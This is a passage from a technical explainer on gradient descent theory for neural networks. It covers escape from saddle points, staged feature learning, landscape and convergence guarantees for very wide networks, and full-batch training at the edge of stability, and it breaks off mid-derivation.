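Gradient descent needs many steps to leave a saddle point if it starts with only a tiny displacement from the saddle in a downhill direction. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a function on which escape is slow from an ordinary random start, because each saddle makes the next one harder to leave.

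Near the first saddle, the function is −ax₁² + bx₂², with a and b positive. At each step, x₁ grows by a factor of 1 + 2ηa and x₂ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηb. At the second saddle, the function decreases along x₂. But x₂ has been shrinking the whole time, so training arrives almost exactly on the surface of starting points from which gradient descent never leaves the saddle. The total time to leave both saddles is at least (a + b)/a times the time to leave the first.

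Du and colleagues chained d such saddles together, joined the pieces smoothly, and mirrored the result so that every random start in a cube around the origin enters such a chain. Each additional saddle multiplies the time by at least 3.72, so gradient descent needs at least 136,000 steps with 10 saddles and at least 69 billion with 20. This is compatible with the avoidance theorem, which doesn't limit the number of steps. In *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, Zuo (2020) found that escape can take exponentially long even with two variables.

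These are worst cases, and neither construction comes from a neural network. Du and colleagues point out that gradient descent may do well on functions with special structure. For example, when it computes the square root of a matrix, it stays away from all the saddles if it starts from reasonable random values.

Adding occasional random perturbations to gradient descent removes the exponential delay. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version that adds a random vector from a small ball to the weights whenever the gradient is small and there has been no perturbation for a while. This restores a component in the downhill direction, even if earlier steps have shrunk it to almost nothing.

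For a tolerance τ, the method finds a point where the gradient is at most τ and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√(ρτ). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps is at most a constant times

(ℓB/τ²) log⁴(dℓB/(τ²δ)).

Here d is the number of weights, B bounds the size of the loss, ℓ bounds the Hessian's eigenvalues, and ρ bounds how fast the Hessian changes. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm, so it has little effect. In Du and colleagues' experiments with 5 and 10 variables, the perturbed method spent about the same number of steps at each saddle, while the number for plain gradient descent grew by a constant factor from one saddle to the next. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound of order 1/τ⁴, up to logarithmic factors, for a version with stochastic gradients. That version also adds random kicks, so the bound does not show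 that mini-batch noise alone is enough.

Jin and colleagues' guarantee does not ensure escape from degenerate saddles. For example, the three-weight loss ½(1 − uvw)² has a saddle at the origin, where the gradient and the Hessian are both zero. This point meets the guarantee's conditions on the gradient and the Hessian, so stopping there counts as success.

### How depth lengthens the wait

The time that training needs to leave such a saddle can be worked out for a product of N weights. Let all N weights start at the same small positive value ε. They stay equal under gradient flow, and for the loss ½(1 − wᴺ)² their common value w changes at the rate

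dw/dt = (1 − wᴺ)wᴺ⁻¹.

While w is small, the bracket is close to 1. For N = 2, the rate is then about w, so w grows exponentially and reaches order 1 after about ln(1/ε) time units. For larger N, dividing by wᴺ⁻¹ and integrating gives a time of (ε^(−(N−2)) − 1)/(N − 2), or roughly ε^(−(N−2))/(N − 2).

| Starting value ε | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 5,000 |
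| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 500,000 |

The two-weight run described earlier started at 0.01 and took 57 steps, or 5.7 time units, with a learning rate of 0.1. This is slightly longer than the time in the table because the bracket slows the last part of the approach. With four weights and the same learning rate, training would need about 50,000 steps.

With two weights, the origin is a strict saddle. The weights grow by the same percentage per unit of time however small they are, so starting ten times closer to the origin lengthens the wait by only 2.3 units of time. With N ≥ 3 weights, the origin is a degenerate saddle, and the percentage growth rate, wᴺ⁻², approaches zero near it. Starting ten times closer then multiplies the wait by about 10 for N = 3 and by about 100 for N = 4.

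The avoidance theorem also does not cover degenerate saddles. For instance, if all three weights start at −ε, they converge to the origin under gradient flow. Such failures are still rare for this loss, because the differences between the squared weights never change. If one weight is smaller in size than the other two, it therefore crosses zero while they are still nonzero. The product then becomes positive, and training can proceed to a solution.

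Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that the same law holds for deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. They start the weights of the first r layers at scale ε and those of the later layers at ordinary size. The escape time does not depend on ε for r = 1, is proportional to ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and is proportional to ε^(−(r−2)) for larger r. How escape time scales with ε therefore depends on the number of layers with small weights, while the total depth changes only the constant factor.

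Rawal and DeWeese's proof uses the fact that, in a linear network, gradient flow preserves the difference between the sums of squared weights in neighbouring layers, just as it preserves u² − v² in the two-weight network. With a smooth activation function, this difference changes, but only slightly while the function's inputs are small. They show that the resulting error stays negligible until the escape is over, so they can describe the whole network during the escape with a single growing quantity.

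The escape time is also inversely proportional to Γ, the length of the average of yx over the data, where x is the input and y the target. Γ measures how strongly the target correlates linearly with the inputs. If two features in the target make contributions to this average that nearly cancel, escape takes longer even though neither feature is weaker. If the average is zero, as in XOR with centred inputs, the theory makes no prediction.

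Rawal and DeWeese tested the law on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used one MNIST condition to set the unknown constant for each r, then predicted the escape times for other starting sizes and for CIFAR-10. The predictions closely matched the measured times and also held for ordinary gradient descent and mini-batch training.

For deep ReLU networks, the Hessian does not exist at the origin. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, replace its eigenvectors with escape directions, along which the weights grow without changing direction. Once the weights follow such a direction, the escape time has a lower bound that scales with the same power of their starting size. In the fastest direction, the deeper layers are close to rank one, so each passes on little more than one combination of its inputs. The first few layers can be more complex. In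 the paper's example on a small data set, the first layer has rank two.

### One feature at a time

After leaving the origin, training may slow down near another saddle at a lower loss, then leave that one too. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle training. At each stage the network learns to do something it could not do before, and the loss curve looks like a staircase.

In the linear example with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, the total squared error of a network with three hidden units falls in steps from 6 to 3, then to 1, then to 0. In suitable units of time, the weights for each eigenvector grow exponentially at a rate equal to the square root of its eigenvalue. If the weights start at size ε = 0.01, the network learns the three features after about 2.7, 3.3 and 4.6 time units, and the drops in error overlap. At ε = 10⁻¹², it learns them after about 16, 20 and 28 units, with clear plateaus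 between the drops. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that the wait near each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1 over the starting size, while the time taken to move to the next saddle does not grow as the starting size shrinks.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extended this picture to convolutional networks and simplified attention layers. A network in which some units are zero, or proportional to others, can behave exactly like a narrower network, and gradient flow preserves these relations. If training stays close to such a state, it approaches the best solution of the narrower network, which is often a saddle of the full one. The network then begins to use another unit. The paper builds on Fukumizu and Amari's critical lines, but the saddles that its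 networks approached came from zero, proportional or linearly dependent units, not from splitting a unit into identical copies.

Training stays near these arrangements for different reasons in different architectures. In linear networks, some directions in the data produce faster growth than others. In attention layers without softmax, small differences between units become large ones. The simplest model of this is dv/dt = v². If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.009, the second is only at 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

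Zhang and colleagues made predictions from this difference and confirmed them in simulations. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention model but had little effect in linear networks. Making all the directions in the data equally strong removed every plateau after the first in linear networks, but only shortened those plateaus in the attention model.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in networks with one hidden layer. During a plateau, the inactive units are too small to affect the output, but they turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When one of them becomes large enough, it joins the active units, and the loss falls quickly as the active units adjust together.

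They tested this on addition modulo 20, encoding each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A network with 18 hidden units learned the waves one by one, strongest first, and its progress closely matched the predictions. According to the theory, learning a wave reduces the loss in proportion to the square of the wave's strength, and a lower bound on the wait before that drop is inversely proportional to the cube of the strength. Halving the strength therefore makes the drop a quarter as large and, other things being equal, the minimum wait eight times longer.

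Kunin and colleagues proved that their method matches gradient flow only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves the full sequence of saddles for certain ReLU networks, but only when the input vectors are perpendicular to one another, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. For deeper networks, a proof covering all of training is an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). The theorems of Rawal and DeWeese and of Bantzis and colleagues cover only the first escape.

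Most of this theory uses gradient flow. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) modelled mini-batch noise and found that it does not fundamentally change the sequence. The noise along each direction is greatest shortly before the network fully learns the corresponding feature.

### Reading a loss curve with steps

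A single drop in the loss can come from learning several features at once. When Rawal and DeWeese's networks, which have one output, leave the first saddle, they start learning all the features in the target together, and these grow in fixed proportions. Linear networks also learn several features at once if the features are equally strong.

Networks can learn in stages even when the curve is smooth. When Zhang and colleagues increased the initial weights to an intermediate size, the plateaus became less distinct, but the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (2026) proves that features can emerge one after another even when the weights do not start small. However, Zhang and colleagues do not expect saddle-to-saddle training in general when the initial weights are large and random, or in tanh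 networks.

Learning in stages does not prove that training passed any saddles. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) studies sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that takes its gradient at a nearby point with higher loss in order to find flatter minima. It amplifies minor features before major ones, and saddle escape does not cause that order. Plateaus can also occur because units saturate or because online training drifts along segments of local minima.

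Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plateau could one day be used to tell that a network is behaving like a narrower one. Every plateau would mean this if the critical points they describe were the only ones, but they do not know whether there are others.

A more direct test for the first plateau, based on the escape times, is to repeat the run several times, making all the initial weights ten times smaller each time. If each reduction lengthens the plateau by the same amount, training is probably leaving a strict saddle at the origin. If each reduction makes the plateau ten or a hundred times longer, the saddle is probably degenerate.

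## What is guaranteed for very wide networks

Training that escapes every saddle can still end in a spurious minimum. For networks with very wide hidden layers, theorists have proved several kinds of stronger guarantee. Some theorems show that every local minimum of a certain type is global. Others show that a path leads from any point to the lowest loss without the loss ever rising, or that the points below any given loss form one connected set. These results describe the landscape, and gradient descent can fail even where they hold. Convergence theorems show that gradient descent itself reaches zero loss, but they require far wider networks. Below, N is the number of training examples.

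### As many equations as errors

Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, start with a network that has d inputs, one hidden layer of m leaky ReLU units, one output and squared error. At a critical point, the derivative for each of the dm first-layer weights is zero. Each derivative is a weighted sum of the errors on the N training examples, so each weight gives a linear equation that the errors must satisfy. If N of these equations are independent, the errors must all be zero. There can be N independent equations only if dm is at least N. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so 77 hidden units would meet this requirement.

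However, the equations may not be independent. In the spurious minima of Yun and colleagues, every hidden unit is on for every example, so all the units give the same d equations. Soudry and Carmon avoid this by multiplying each unit's output on each example by its own random factor, much like the noise in dropout (a method that randomly switches units off during training). They prove that, for almost every choice of inputs and factors, every local minimum where the loss is differentiable then has zero loss. The result can still fail for particular choices, including the one in an ordinary network, where all the factors equal 1. It therefore doesn't contradict the theorem by Yun and colleagues, but it also doesn't cover the networks that people normally train.

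Nguyen and Hein assume no random factors, but they require a hidden layer with at least N − 1 units, a smooth and strictly increasing activation function such as the logistic function, and N distinct training inputs. Under these conditions, for almost every choice of weights, the wide layer's output vectors on the N examples are linearly independent when each is extended by a constant 1. Gori and Tesi had assumed this property for the inputs themselves. Nguyen and Hein conclude that a local minimum is global if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue and the weight matrices above the wide layer have full column rank.

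No minimum meets all the theorem's conditions, because the condition on the Hessian rules out those with zero loss. At zero loss, the Hessian is a sum of one rank-one matrix for each example and output. A network this wide has more weights than there are matrices in the sum, so every minimum with zero loss is flat in some direction. A second version of the theorem restricts the condition to the weights just after the wide layer, but the same count rules it out once that layer has N units. Whether the flat minima are good or bad remains open.

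### No bad valleys

The counterexamples to Yu's theorem and its successor showed that networks of any width can have spurious minima, which are local minima that are not global. Researchers therefore looked for a weaker property that wide networks do have.

A valley is a connected region in which the loss stays below some level. It is bad if the loss inside it never comes close to the lowest possible value. Without bad valleys, a path leads from any point to a loss as near to the lowest as one likes, and the loss never rises along the way. Nguyen (2019), in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, proved that a deep network has no bad valleys if

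- one hidden layer has at least N units, and each layer after it is narrower than the one before
- the activation function is leaky ReLU or a similar strictly increasing function made of straight pieces
- no two training inputs are identical
- the loss is a convex function of the outputs.

For ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer needs at least N units.

The proof constructs the path. If the outputs of the wide layer on the N examples have rank below N, some of its units are redundant, because their outputs are linear combinations of those of other units. The redundant units' outgoing weights can go to zero while the other units' outgoing weights adjust to keep the network's outputs the same. The redundant units' incoming weights can then change, without affecting the network's outputs, until the rank is N. At that point, the layers above can produce any outputs on the N examples. Moving the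 outputs in a straight line towards the targets never raises the loss, because the loss is convex in the outputs.

Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, proved a related result for every continuous activation function, including ReLU. Only the last hidden layer needs N units, but the loss must again be convex and all the examples must differ in at least one input coordinate. Under these conditions, there are no bad basins, meaning bounded sets of spurious minima with higher loss all around them. This guarantee is weaker because it does not rule out a bad valley that slopes down forever towards infinity. They also showed that the threshold of N cannot be lowered, since for any N distinct one-dimensional inputs there are targets and a network with N − 1 hidden units that has a strict spurious minimum.

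A small example shows how a flat spurious minimum can exist where there is no bad valley. In *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), Sun, Li and colleagues plot the loss of a network with two weights, one example and an unusual activation function, −(z − 1)²/8. The loss is

L(v, w) = (1 + v(w − 1)²/8)².

At w = 1, it equals 1 whatever the value of v. If v is positive, a small change in w can only raise the loss, so every such point is a spurious minimum. But v can decrease to −1 along this line without changing the loss. From there, raising w to about 3.83 reduces the loss to zero.

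Gradient descent does not follow this route, because the gradient is zero everywhere on the line. Under gradient flow, v² − (w − 1)²/2 stays constant, so every run that starts with v greater than |w − 1|/√2 ends at a spurious minimum. If the starting points are spread evenly in all directions around v = 0, w = 1, about 30 percent of runs fail, so the absence of bad valleys does not make failure unlikely.

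### One connected valley

A network without bad valleys can still have several good ones separated by regions of higher loss, like the two branches of the curve uv = 1 in the first section. Nguyen proved that enough width joins these valleys. For leaky ReLU, if the first hidden layer has at least 2N units and the later layers become steadily narrower, the points below any given loss form one connected set, so all global minima belong to a single valley. For ReLU, all hidden layers need 2N units.

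In a network with twice the width, 2N units, any N units with linearly independent outputs are enough to produce the network's current outputs. The other N can therefore take on the weights of a different solution without changing those outputs. The outgoing weights can then shift from the old units to the new ones.

Nguyen points out that gradient descent can fail even when the landscape is connected, since it can stop at a saddle point or start from a poor initialization.

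### When gradient descent itself converges

A proof that training converges can ignore the shape of the landscape and follow the errors directly. Let r be the vector of residuals, the differences between the network's N outputs and their targets, and let L = ½‖r‖². Let J be the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight, with one row per example. The gradient of the loss is then Jᵀr, and gradient flow moves the weights at the rate −Jᵀr. The outputs change at J times that rate, so

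dr/dt = −Kr, with K = JJᵀ.

K is the kernel matrix. Its entry for examples i and j shows how strongly a step that reduces the error on example j changes the output on example i. The loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −rᵀKr.

If the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ, then rᵀKr is at least λ‖r‖², which is 2λL. As long as this bound holds, L falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt). With λ = 0.1, L falls by a factor of 1000 within ln(1000)/0.2, or about 35, time units.

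At any critical point with nonzero loss, Jᵀr is zero although r is not, so Kr = 0 and K is singular. This includes every spurious minimum and every saddle with nonzero loss. A network with fewer weights than examples always has a singular K, so the argument above never applies to it.

What remains is to show that training stays away from the singular points. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, did this for a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units,

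f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x).

The outgoing weights aₖ are set randomly to 1 or −1 and stay fixed. The incoming weights start from a standard normal distribution, and every input has length 1. The entry of K for examples i and j is then xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units that are on for both examples.

At the start, this fraction is an average over m independent random units, so in a wide network it is close to its expected value. For two inputs at an angle θ, that value is (π − θ)/(2π). Du and colleagues proved that the resulting matrix has a positive smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, if no two inputs are parallel. With two examples at right angles, λ₀ is 0.5, and the loss falls by a factor of 1,000 within about 7 time units. If the angle is 10 degrees, λ₀ is about 0.035 and the bound rises to about 99 time units, since it is harder to fit different targets to similar inputs.

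### Why width keeps the kernel still

During training, K changes only when units switch on or off for some example. Great width makes this rare. The factor 1/√m reduces the gradient for each unit, so each weight vector moves by at most

√N‖r(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

With four times as many units, each unit moves at most half as far. The network's outputs can still change as much as training requires, because the units' small movements add up. Because each unit moves so little, it can switch on or off for an example only if its total input on that example started close to zero, which is true of few units.

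The argument seems to be circular. The errors shrink fast because K hardly changes, K hardly changes because the weights move little, and the weights move little because the errors shrink fast. Du and colleagues resolve this by asking what could fail first. If the network is wide enough, the weights cannot travel far enough to spoil K before the errors have vanished, so none of the three conditions ever fails. They guarantee that K keeps an eigenvalue of at least λ₀/2, so L falls at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t). For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, the width must be at least a constant times

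N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

The theorem also covers ordinary full-batch gradient descent if the learning rate is at most of order λ₀/N². Its bound on the number of steps then grows as N²/λ₀². The proof does not require the targets to be related to the inputs, so it also applies to random labels, from which the network can learn nothing that carries over to new data. In experiments with 1,000 random inputs and random targets, wider networks trained faster, their units switched less often, and their weights stayed closer to their starting values.

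Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had found the same stability slightly earlier in deep networks with smooth activation functions, and gave K its usual name. According to *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), their result is that K becomes a fixed matrix when the layers are infinitely wide. This matrix depends on the number of layers and stays the same up to any finite training time. For deep networks of finite width, Nguyen cites proofs including those in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* by Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018). They show that full-batch or stochastic gradient descent reaches zero training error if the width of every hidden layer is a large enough polynomial in the number of examples and the depth.

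### A condition weaker than convexity

K does not have to stay constant for the argument to work. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, base it on a version of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

for some positive μ. In words, the gradient may be small only where the loss is small too. Since gradient flow lowers L at the rate ‖∇L‖², the condition gives a decrease at least as fast as exp(−2μt). For squared error it holds whenever the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ. It is enough if this is true in a ball around the starting point, with a radius of order 1/μ. A global minimum then exists inside the ball, and gradient descent finds it.

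The two-weight loss ½(1 − uv)² satisfies the condition with equality if μ is replaced by u² + v², which is K for this network. The condition fails only at the origin, the loss's one saddle point. Even so, the loss is not convex near any of its minima, because where uv is slightly greater than 1, the determinant of the Hessian is negative and the loss curves downwards in one direction. Liu and colleagues show that this is typical of networks with more weights than examples, because the solutions form curved surfaces and a convex function cannot have a curved set of minima. Liu and colleagues therefore consider convexity unsuitable for analysing these networks, even close to a solution.

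Liu and colleagues expect the condition to hold over most of the space of weights. With P weights and N examples, counting equations suggests that the points where K is singular form a set with P − N + 1 fewer dimensions than the whole space. This correctly gives a single point for the two-weight network. But the count is only a rule of thumb. In a ReLU network, K is singular wherever all the units of a layer are off for every example, and this happens throughout a region of positive volume, however many weights the network has.

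For wide networks with smooth activation functions, the condition provably holds near a random start. The second derivatives of the outputs shrink as 1/√m, so K can change only by order 1/√m within a ball of fixed size. The same holds for convolutional and residual networks.

Very large models may not be overparameterised, even with hundreds of billions of weights, because their training sets grow as well. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models behave like overparameterised ones until the loss is low, although no choice of weights fits the training data exactly. They relax the condition to hold only above some level of loss, and gradient descent then provably reaches about that level.

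### Required widths and actual widths

The guarantees require very different widths. The last column gives the number of units each one requires for the 60,000 images of MNIST and a single output.

| Guarantee | Source | Required width | Units for MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero loss at differentiable minima, with random factors | Soudry and Carmon | N/d, one hidden layer | 77 |
| No bad basins | Li and colleagues | N, last hidden layer | 60,000 |
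| One connected valley, leaky ReLU | Nguyen | 2N, first hidden layer | 120,000 |
| Gradient descent reaches zero loss | Du and colleagues | N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), times a constant | more than 10²⁸, times a constant |

Some real networks come close to the conditions in the second and third rows. Nguyen and Hein mention one with 10,000 hidden units for 50,000 examples and another with 400,000 hidden units for 1.1 million examples. Li and colleagues compare the 1.2 million images of ImageNet with the widest layers of two image classifiers, VGG and Inception, which have 3 million and 1.3 million neurons. But VGG and Inception are convolutional networks, in which many neurons share the same weights, and the theorems are for fully connected networks.

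No real network comes near the size in the last row. Li and colleagues cite a convergence proof for deep networks that needs a width of order N¹⁰. Later proofs require smaller networks, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) lists two from 2020. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi required only that the number of weights exceed N², which for MNIST is 3.6 billion weights, or about 4.6 million hidden units. Ji and Telgarsky reduced the required width to a power of a logarithm, but only for logistic loss and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses a property that deep networks lack.

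*Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves convergence at even smaller widths, but for simpler networks. The required width does not grow with the number of examples. It is proportional to a rank that can be as small as the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is smaller. Linear networks with one hidden layer were already known to have no spurious minima, so the result adds a guarantee about how fast training converges.

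*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose hidden units square their input. Earlier work showed that gradient flow reaches the global minimum of the penalised loss if there are at least as many hidden units as inputs. The new analysis finds that fewer units are enough, because the penalty favours low-rank solutions.

In experiments, training improves gradually as networks get wider, with no threshold. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports teacher-student runs with ReLU and S-shaped units. As the students became wider, the curvature of the loss became more even across directions, and training needed fewer steps. These results are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that the kernel argument explains the improvement.

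### Training that barely moves the weights

The main objection to the kernel proofs is that they exclude most of what training does. If K stays fixed, the network behaves like a linear model in its weights. Its outputs are their initial values plus J times the change in the weights, where J stays as it was at the random start. The hidden units respond to much the same inputs as before training, so the network does not learn features. Researchers call this lazy training.

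A network this wide can fit the data without backpropagation through its hidden layers. Soudry and Carmon note that once the last hidden layer has at least N units, training only the output weights, which is a convex problem, reaches zero loss from almost every random start. Du and colleagues add that the resulting function differs from the one obtained by training the hidden layer, although both fit the data perfectly.

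For the two-weight network, the kernel argument can greatly overestimate training time. At u = v = 0.01, K is 0.0002. K only grows from there, so the bound is valid, and it guarantees a thousandfold fall in the loss within about 17,000 time units. Gradient flow needs about 6.3, because K grows almost ten-thousandfold in that time, to about 1.94, which speeds up training. The networks in the previous section that start with small weights and learn one feature at a time also depend on their kernels changing, so a proof that relies on the kernel staying fixed cannot describe them.

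### The mean-field limit

The weights change more in a different limit, where the output is divided by m instead of √m and the learning rate is raised to match. Each unit then contributes so little that the units' weights have to change appreciably to alter the output. As m grows, individual weights matter less, and theorists describe the network by the distribution of its units over incoming and outgoing weights. Physicists call such a description a mean-field limit.

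The loss is convex as a function of this distribution. A network that takes half its units from each of two equally good networks produces exactly the average of their outputs, and its loss is no higher than theirs. Averaging the two networks' weights instead can produce a much worse network, as in Grosse's argument against convexity.

Convexity alone is not enough, because gradient descent moves existing units and cannot create new ones. If a unit with certain weights would lower the loss but no existing unit has weights close to those, training may never reach them. Chizat and Bach's 2018 theorem therefore assumes that the starting weights densely cover the space of possible units. As *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) states the result, gradient flow can then converge only to global minima. Earlier proofs covered ReLU, as well as bounded functions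 such as the logistic function in networks with one output. The 2026 paper extends the result to GELU and SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU, and to a single attention layer.

This theorem answers the objection about features, but it shows only where gradient flow can end if it converges, not that it must converge or how long it takes. It also requires infinitely many units, so it cannot predict how many a small student network needs, even though one or two extra units made a large difference in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

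*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers networks that have both finite width and weights that move freely. Only one block, near the output, must be wider than a multiple of the number of examples. The theorem guarantees only that gradient descent arrives near a critical point. Critical points outside an exceptional set are global minima, but the theorem does not rule out a run ending near one of the exceptions.

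## What full-batch gradient descent does with ordinary step sizes

The convergence theorems for wide networks assume gradient flow or very small learning rates, for which the loss falls at every step. People usually train with much larger learning rates, at which full-batch training behaves in a way that neither gradient flow nor classical optimisation theory predicts. The learning rate also affects which minima training can settle in.

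### The stability threshold

Near a minimum, as near a saddle, each step multiplies the displacement along the sharpest direction by 1 − ηS, where η is the step size and S is the sharpness. If S is below 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and the displacement shrinks. If S is above 2/η, the factor is less than −1, so every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

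For general functions, the classical result is the descent lemma, which Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, take as their starting point. If the sharpness is at most ℓ everywhere, one step lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖∇L‖².

This guarantees progress whenever η is below 2/ℓ and the gradient is not zero.

The two-weight loss ½(1 − uv)² has no such bound ℓ because its minima can be arbitrarily sharp, but the threshold still applies to each minimum separately. With η = 0.5, the threshold is 4. The minimum at (1, 1) has a sharpness of 2, so the factor is 0 and one step from nearby removes almost all the error. The minimum at (2, 0.5) has a sharpness of 4.25, so the factor is −1.125 and a small error grows by about 12.5 percent per step. The network computes the same function at both minima, but gradient descent can stop at the second only by landing on it exactly.

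The learning rate therefore determines which minima gradient descent can settle in. In this example, it can settle in any minimum with a sharpness below 20 when η = 0.1, but only in those below 4 when η = 0.5. It cannot settle in any when η is above 1, because the flattest minima have a sharpness of 2.

### Sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch training and found that training can succeed without keeping it below 2/η, a condition that the descent lemma suggests is necessary.

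One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 tanh units and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With squared error and a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose for almost all of training but stayed below the threshold of 600. The researchers call this rise progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the threshold, now 200, partway through. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther each time. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss, but the loss jumped after about 215 steps.

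But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at 200 or just above, and the loss went up and down from step to step while falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped near the new threshold of 300, so the tendency to sharpen had persisted even while the sharpness stayed near 200.

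They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, with both squared error and cross-entropy, as well as in deep linear networks and a transformer. Standard momentum with coefficient β raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9.

Staying below the threshold can be very slow. When Cohen and colleagues approximated gradient flow on the image classifier VGG, trained on all of CIFAR-10, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the threshold is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps. In a separate test, the textbook choice of setting the learning rate to 1 divided by the current sharpness did much worse than fixing it at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the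 fixed rate often increased the loss.

This pattern has exceptions. Sharpness rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy data, so a stable learning rate may be practical there. Sharpness sometimes falls at the start of training, and with cross-entropy loss it usually falls at the end. In ReLU networks, the oscillation can begin when sharpness is slightly below 2/η.

### Where the sharpening comes from

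In the two-weight network, the sharpness along the line u = v = t is the larger of 1 − t² and 3t² − 1. As training moves away from the origin, the sharpness falls from 1 to 0.5, at t ≈ 0.71, and then rises to 2 at the minimum. For a product of N weights, with N at least 3, the sharpness rises from 0 at the origin to N at the minimum where all the weights are 1.

Larger networks sharpen for a related reason. Cohen and colleagues report that, with squared error, one part of the Hessian, the sum of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the output gradients gᵢ, usually dominates and keeps growing during training. Up to a constant factor, this sum has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the kernel matrix K, so progressive sharpening is largely growth of the kernel. The convergence proofs for very wide networks rule out such growth, which fits the observation that wide networks sharpen less.

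For cross-entropy with two classes, each term gᵢgᵢᵀ is also multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the sharpness can fall at the end of training even while the gradients gᵢ keep growing.

These calculations describe the growth but don't explain why training consistently moves towards sharper regions. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), which is mainly about mini-batch training, lists proofs of progressive sharpening for linear networks with one hidden layer. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), proofs also exist for deep linear networks, but there is still no quantitative explanation of progressive sharpening in realistic nonlinear networks.

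*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves for a nonlinear case that the sharpness increases at every step until it passes 2/η, but only for learning rates η of at least 0.9 and starting weights within a narrow range. The same units stay active during this phase. The sharpness rises because some examples move closer to the decision boundary, where the logistic loss curves more strongly.

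The optimiser seems to matter little before training reaches the edge of stability. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained the same network with ten optimisers and learning rates from one ten-millionth to 1, using large batches of 4,096 images. After they corrected for how much momentum enlarges each step, the optimisers' loss and sharpness curves almost coincided until each reached its own edge. The curves' shape depended on the architecture. At low learning rates, sharpness ended below its initial value. Lee and Lee treat this as a separate regime, but every run had the same number of steps, so the low-rate runs had covered only the beginning of the path.

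### How oscillation brings the sharpness down

If the loss were exactly quadratic, the swings at the edge would grow without limit. To see what stops them, let w̄ be the midpoint of the oscillation, e the sharpest direction, and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at w̄ + xe is approximately

∇L + xSe + ½x²∇S,

with L, S and their gradients taken at w̄. The second term produces the oscillation. It changes sign with x, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The third term contains x² and points the same way on both sides. Since gradient descent moves against the gradient, this term pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and a swing twice as wide pushes four times as hard. Damian and colleagues call this effect self-stabilisation.

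Their simplified equations follow two numbers, the displacement x and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. At each step,

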